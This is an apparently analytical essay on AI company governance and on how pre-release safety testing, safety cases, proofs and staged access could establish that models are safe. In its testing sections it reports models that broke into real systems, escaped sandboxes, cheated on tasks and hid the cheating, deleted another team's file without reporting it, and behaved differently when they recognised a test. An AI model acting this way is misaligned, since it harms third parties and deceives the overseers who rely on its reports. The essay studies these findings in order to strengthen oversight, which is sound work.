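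In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit would have received shares and given up control. Investors wanted an ordinary share structure, and SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could have halved a $40 billion funding round if OpenAI had not finished restructuring by the end of 2025. Former employees, charities and academics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, and it completed the revised plan that October.

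#### Who holds which power

OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation's safety and security committee can demand changes to a model or stop its release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also tell Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes to its governance. Under Delaware law, the directors must approve an amendment to the company's charter before shareholders vote on it, so the foundation can block an amendment by replacing the directors if it acts in time.

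Critics object most strongly to the end of OpenAI's profit cap. The foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion, but lost its claim to nearly all of the extreme profits that AGI might bring. Altman replied that the cap had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. His argument was reasonable as far as raising money was concerned, but the cap only mattered if AI became extraordinarily profitable, and in that case the public would have the strongest reason to want a share.

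Another objection is that mostly the same people sit on the boards of OpenAI's foundation and its company. When the restructuring took effect, Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, was the only foundation director who was not also a director of the company. Delaware's attorney general required the foundation to have at least one more such director within a year. Even with two, a board can hardly supervise a company that most of its members also run, so critics such as Public Citizen doubt that the foundation would ever use its powers. OpenAI answers that the foundation keeps full legal control and now has the money to do a great deal of good.

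OpenAI has also shortened the mission statement in its tax filings. Earlier filings described AI that "safely benefits humanity", free of the need to make a profit. A later filing mentions neither safety nor profit and gives only the aim of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. That wording comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, so the company did not invent it to escape a duty.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

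Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees own no shares they could profit from, and they choose their own successors after consulting the company.

The trustees cannot directly veto a model's training or release. They are entitled to advance notice of some major corporate changes, but otherwise they must act through the directors they choose. This keeps people who are not managers out of daily decisions, but it makes the Trust slow. If management wanted to release a dangerous model next week, the trustees would need directors who already knew about the danger and were willing to act.

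The trustees of Anthropic's Trust gradually used their power to choose directors. The first director they chose joined the board in May 2024, and their choices became a majority of the board only in spring 2026. Critics pointed out that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and that Anthropic did not give the size of that supermajority when it announced the Trust. Some investments carry no votes, such as Google's large stake in 2025, so a smaller group than the ownership figures suggest could change the rules.

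Anthropic describes the shareholders' power as a failsafe for an experiment that might go wrong, and says that the required majority rises as the Trust gains power. It is reasonable to have some way to correct a badly designed trust, since the trustees could also make serious mistakes. However, this power belongs to shareholders, whose financial interests the Trust is meant to balance. A court or a public official could be given a say instead, as Delaware's attorney general was at OpenAI.

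In February 2026 Anthropic weakened one of its central promises because of competition. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if its safeguards were not good enough for a model's abilities, and the new version no longer promised to do so regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world would be less safe. The race models give some support to this argument, but every competitor can make it. The change is weak evidence about the Trust's power, because the Trust's directors were not yet a majority and the trustees may have agreed with it. It is stronger evidence that a company can weaken its safety promises while keeping its mission lock.

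The same month, Anthropic refused to remove limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, despite pressure from the Pentagon. The Pentagon labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic's managers made the decision to refuse, and nothing public suggests that they needed the trustees to insist on it. Leaders who believe in a mission can protect it without being forced to, but the trustees would matter more if those leaders left or changed their minds.

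### How each device fared

| Device | Pressure applied | What gave way | What held |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute's mandate, set by ministers | Government emphasis on security and growth | Work on bias, and "safety" in the name | Testing and AI control research |
| American centre's mandate, set by the Commerce Secretary | International competition, hostility to regulation and White House control | Public reports on leading models, stable leadership and some independence | Testing agreements and technical guidance |
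| International network's shared purpose | Members' new priorities | "Safety" in the name | All ten members and joint work on methods |
| Voluntary access to models | A company's refusal, then American demands to test first | British testing of Mythos 5.1 before release | The White House withdrew its demand within weeks |
| OpenAI board's power to dismiss the chief executive | Threats by staff to leave, with jobs on offer at Microsoft | The dismissal, and most of the board | The legal power to dismiss |
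| OpenAI's profit cap and non-profit control | Investors' demand for ordinary shares | The cap | The foundation's control of board appointments, after attorneys general intervened |
| Anthropic's Trust and safety policy | Competition from other developers | The promise to pause even if others continued | The trustees' power to choose a majority of directors |

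## Whether safety can be demonstrated before release

A strict release rule needs a test that a result could fail, and "the model is safe" is too vague to test. Stanford HAI recommends asking what exactly a company claims about its AI, what it tested, and whether the two match. A testable claim would name the model version, its permitted users and uses, and how often a particular kind of failure may happen.

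A joint laboratory could use several methods to gather evidence that a model is safe. In behavioural testing, testers run the model many times and count its failures. A safety case combines test results with other evidence in a written argument. A formal proof shows mathematically that a piece of software has a precisely defined property. Under staged access, the developer gives the model to a few users first and learns from what happens.

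### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers run a model 3,000 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^3000. With 95% confidence, the testers can rule out any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3000 = 1/1000.

More generally, n trials without a failure put an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. At a million uses a day, a limit of 1 in 1,000 still allows up to 1,000 failures daily. Testers would need about three million clean trials to lower that to one a day. A single failure in the original 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

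Three million trials are practical for short questions, which computers can ask and mark automatically. They are much harder when each trial requires an agent to work alone for a day, because finishing in a month would take 100,000 copies of the agent running at once.

Showing that an AI system is dangerous takes far fewer tests than showing that it is safe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs during hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models were off. Those 43 runs were enough to show that this set-up was unsafe.

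The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only 80% of them, 3,000 apparently clean trials limit the rate to 1 in 800. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a missed failure. The company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. A fourth was in tests with internet access that the search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incident as serious.

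A release rule should be based on how often a model fails when it has the chance to. Four incidents in 481 million records don't measure this, because in most of those records the model probably had no chance to break into anything. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a mistake had left the model connected to the internet.

The laboratory should limit how often developers can retry a safety test. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials by luck. If a developer submits ten equally unsafe versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The laboratory would need to record every failed attempt and require more trials after each one.

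Rates per use are a poor guide to deliberate misuse, since an attacker chooses what to ask and can ask again. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often an attack gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt, and it lists a rate of 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on requests about chemical weapons. That is among its better published results, but if 50 attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about half the time. A developer that relies on such safeguards also has to show that it would notice and stop a persistent attacker.

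A rule that required safeguards to be unbreakable would currently block every model. The UK government reported in December 2025 that every system AISI had tested remained vulnerable, although the time AISI's experts needed to find a general weakness had grown from minutes to several hours between model generations. The rule could instead require safeguards to withstand attacks by a specified team for a specified time. The laboratory would have to raise that standard as attackers got better tools.

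### Whether the tests resemble use

All these figures apply to ordinary use only if the tests are a fair sample of it. Gray Swan's comparison of how often agents cheat shows why a fair sample is hard to get. An agent cheats if it tampers with its score, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

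Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. The averages included 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

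Differences this large are good evidence that some models cheat much more than others. The test is weaker evidence of how often a model would cheat at work. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, but if a model does the same thing every time, five runs give no more information than one. If only the 25 scenarios count as independent samples, a model that never cheated in them could still cheat in up to 11% of similar scenarios.

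*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that all five models AISI had tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. These results look much worse than a cheating rate of 0.8% of runs, but the two findings are compatible, because a model that cheats that rarely has still cheated. The tasks were also different. A release rule would have to specify which tasks count and whether one instance of cheating is enough to fail a model.

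Anthropic's sandbox tests raise the same problem of definition. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

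*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test of this kind that Anthropic runs. The agent gets a routine task in a weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to behave badly far less often than earlier models. The same model could therefore pass or fail a 5% limit, depending on whether reaching outside counts as a failure or only misusing what is there, so the laboratory should choose the definition before it sees the results.

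Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox's rules to the agent, reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. This is encouraging, but it means a test result applies only to a model under the conditions tested. If a company bought the model and left out those measures, the laboratory's evidence would no longer apply.

#### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. On 2 December 2026 AISI published results from its tests of unreleased models. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its behaviour in that test therefore cannot be treated as that of a model unaware that it might be observed. But the figure does not show that the test was misleading, because a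 model that considers the possibility may still reject it or behave the same either way.

In its own audit, Anthropic found evidence from inside the model that connected awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers do not know how to correct the other test results.

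One small experiment suggests the correction could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. If other failures were also about five times as common when a model did not expect a test, 3,000 clean trials would show only that the real failure rate was at most 1 in 200, or up to 5,000 failures in a million uses. But peralice calls the findings very tentative, and they come from a single artificial environment.

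OpenAI found the opposite pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared agents' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose of the test moved its results substantially in opposite directions. A model that misunderstands a test can therefore look more dangerous than it is.

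A model can cause harm because it believes that nothing around it is real. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the systems it broke into were real. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests because of an incident of its own. By October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designs them. It could then resume most of the work. A joint laboratory would need similar containment before its first dangerous test, well before it decides whether to release anything.

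Testing is still useful despite these results, but nobody can know without checking whether tests make a model look safer than it is. The laboratory would have to compare test results with behavior in real use for each important model, which it can only do once someone is using the model.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case starts with a specific claim, such as that vetted hospitals can use a model while the chance of serious harm stays below a stated level. It then divides the claim into parts that evidence can support. A developer might argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that it would not use the ability without being asked, or that other safeguards would stop it in time. Reviewers can challenge each part separately and see which parts rest on assumptions.

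Suppose a model attempts a forbidden action once in 1,000 uses, and a monitor misses one attempt in 100. If the misses are unrelated to how the attempts come about, ten forbidden actions get through in a million uses. If the monitor misses exactly the kinds of attempts this model tends to make, up to 1,000 could get through. The safety case therefore needs evidence on the model and monitor together, as well as a rate for each.

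Human approval is another safeguard that can be weaker than it appears. Anthropic's coding agent used to ask users for permission at every step. The company's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as requests increased. A safety case that relies on a person to check each action should include evidence that people actually do so.

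The evidence also goes out of date. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, AISI, 2026) found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent's mistakes are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A monitor's record with last year's model therefore only weakly supports a claim about this year's. Each case should name the versions it covers and expire when the developer replaces one of them.

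Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about the model Claude Mythos Preview, is close to a safety case. It sets out a threat model and specific pathways to harm before assessing the risk. To its credit, the company clarified three days after publication that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. That difference could decide whether the argument holds, so someone outside the company should check such details before a release.

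The conclusions are hard to test because they are stated in words. Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as "very low" when it released them in June, then raised the rating to "low" in September because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. That was the right response to new evidence, but neither rating has a published probability, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the evidence would have to be before Anthropic withheld a model.

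A numerical estimate of the risk would at least show where two experts disagreed, although nobody can directly measure a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A laboratory could compare its developers' estimates with those of the separate team that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, and treat a large gap as a reason to wait.

### What machine-checked proofs cover

A formal proof covers every case its statement includes, which no number of trials can do. In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. The proofs for one library for RISC-V chips show that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much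 larger scale* (2026) compares this work with the 20 person-years experts spent verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

These are proofs about code, where people can define correct behaviour exactly, for example as the absence of memory errors. "Gives no useful help to someone planning an attack" has no such definition, because whether an answer is harmful depends on who receives it and what they already know. A proof might show that a small change in an input can't change a network's output by more than some amount, but it wouldn't show that the original output was acceptable. Building the provably safe models hoped for in the MAGIC proposal would require a mathematical definition of safe conduct and a way to prove that a model meets it.

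Proofs are much more promising for the software around a model than for the model itself. They could cover a sandbox, a system that controls access to the weights, or a program that permanently records what an agent did. AI makes such proofs easy enough to produce that they could be required for the most critical parts. But a proof covers only the system it describes. The sandboxes in Anthropic's four incidents failed because someone had misconfigured them, and a proof about the sandbox's code would have prevented this only if it also covered the configuration.

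### Staged access

Since tests, arguments and proofs all leave some doubt, a developer can let a small group use the model first. If 100 organisations each use it 1,000 times a day for 30 days, they make three million uses. If none fails, and someone would have noticed a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate falls to about 1 in a million. Because these uses are real, testers don't have to guess what people will do.

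Vetted organisations have trained staff and reasons to behave well, so a month without misuse among them is weak evidence of what would happen if anyone could buy access. Staged access is therefore better for finding accidents than for predicting attacks. Harm may also occur during the trial, so the laboratory needs evidence beforehand that the worst plausible accident would be tolerable.

Anthropic used this approach with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, giving it to selected organisations that could use its hacking ability to find and fix flaws in their own software. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic explains that the potential damage was too great for a general release. It expected wider release of similar models to become appropriate as defenders secured important systems and safeguards improved. On this reasoning, an unchanged model can become safe enough to release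 when defences against its misuse improve.

By June Anthropic was releasing its models in two versions. *Behold Mythos!* describes how selected partners got Mythos 5 and the public got Fable 5, which had additional safeguards. The November models followed the same pattern. According to Pogorelec, Fable 5.2 blocks high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research, and a less capable model answers those requests. Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. Other business customers can still use it inside a product that scans code for flaws, which limits what they can do with it, so Anthropic doesn't have to vet each of them in the same way.

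In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic says its safeguards are equally strong. That would be an improvement for biologists with harmless questions. But the safeguards could be blocking fewer requests because they are more accurate or because they are more lenient, and the number of blocked requests alone can't show which. A laboratory should also ask what share of dangerous requests got through.

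### Who decided on releases in 2026

Anthropic itself decided to restrict Mythos Preview, and published its reasoning and a risk report. If Anthropic refused an organisation that wanted the model to protect its systems, the organisation had no independent body to appeal to, and nor did anyone who thought that even selected organisations should not have it.

The US government took a larger role that summer. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that made Anthropic disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many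 Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Plenty of evidence about the two withdrawn models had been published, but it came from their developer, Anthropic. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page that records the suspension, gives the length of Anthropic's report on them as 319 pages. In it, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour as better than that of most earlier Claude models. It also disclosed that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its evaluation awareness was significant and not always visible in what it wrote.

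The government's standard is not public. According to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), by August the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but was not releasing it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the two models failed a test in June, or whether they passed one in July. The government has good reason to keep individual test questions secret, because developers could train models to answer them, but that reason does not apply to the threshold for withdrawing a model or to who makes the decision.

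Companies also have few ways to challenge such an order. American export controls on commercial technology normally rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual court review of agency decisions. A company can ask the department to reconsider or make a constitutional argument, but either could take longer than the 19 days the models were unavailable. Customers abroad also lost access and had even less say in the decision.

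The withdrawal showed that a government can act within days, which matters if a model is dangerous. A joint laboratory would want the same speed, with better safeguards against misuse of that power. It could suspend a release immediately, publish its reasons within a week except for dangerous details, and let a separate panel confirm or lift the suspension within a month. If the panel missed the deadline, the suspension should continue if the unresolved question was about catastrophic risk. Otherwise it should lapse, so that a government could not keep a foreign competitor off the market by delaying.

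The American-led coalition that Amodei and Hassabis proposed at the G7 would apply staged access to whole countries by giving frontier models only to trusted partners. This could reduce theft and help allies protect their systems. But trusting a government doesn't show that a model is safe, and a trusted ally could still have an accident with an unreliable one. The proposal also left open who would judge the evidence about a model and how a country could contest its exclusion. MacAskill's draft treaty would put deployment to a vote, which settles who decides but leaves the other questions open.

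### Different rules for findings, tools and models

Most of these tests apply to trained models, but a safety laboratory would also produce research findings and tools for testing or monitoring. Models, findings and tools can do harm in different ways, and the laboratory's chances to correct a mistake would differ for each.

Because a research finding has no failure rate to measure, reviewers have to ask what a capable reader could do with it that they could not do already, and whether it would help defenders more than attackers. The laboratory can correct or retract a paper, but readers will still know the method. The laboratory therefore cannot undo a decision to publish a dual-use finding, though it can reverse a decision to wait.

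A tool can do harm by giving false confidence. Before releasing a monitor, the laboratory should measure how many forbidden actions it misses and how often it raises false alarms, testing it on the kinds of model that customers will monitor. If one action in 10,000 is forbidden and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of permitted actions, about 100 of every 101 alarms will be false even if it catches every forbidden action, and staff may start to ignore them. The laboratory should publish both error rates with the tool and measure them again for new models.

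Tests need some secrecy to keep working, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private. A laboratory could publish the method, let companies run practice versions, and keep the real items for its own evaluators. If the items leaked, the laboratory would have to write new ones, because the old ones would no longer be a fair test.

A trained model needs the strictest rule, since it can do harm in ways its developers never tested. How strict the rule should be also depends on where the model runs. The laboratory can switch off a model on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June, but if companies hold the weights, the laboratory has to trust each of them to delete every copy. Licensing terms like those CGIAR or CEPI uses could require deletion, but an inspector could not prove that no copy remained.

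| Output | Main evidence needed before release | Can the laboratory recall it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research finding | Expert review of what readers could do with it | No |
| Tool run as a service | Missed failures and false alarms on current models | Yes |
| Tool supplied as software | The same, plus a review of what the code reveals | It can stop updates, but copies remain |
| Model run on the laboratory's computers | Tests, a safety case and staged access | Yes, but not what the model has already produced or done |
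| Model weights held by licensed companies | The same, plus evidence of each company's security | Only if every holder deletes its copies |
| Published model weights | Evidence that the model is safe even after others retrain it | No |

A recall prevents more harm the sooner someone notices the problem. Suppose a hosted model fails once in 1,000 uses, people use it a million times a day, and the laboratory takes three days to detect the failures and switch it off. The model will have failed about 3,000 times. If the laboratory had published the weights, the failures could continue for as long as anyone ran the model. For ordinary errors, a laboratory can therefore accept weaker evidence of safety for a hosted model than for published weights. It should not relax the standard for a failure that could kill many people the first time, because switching the model off afterwards would not undo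 the harm.
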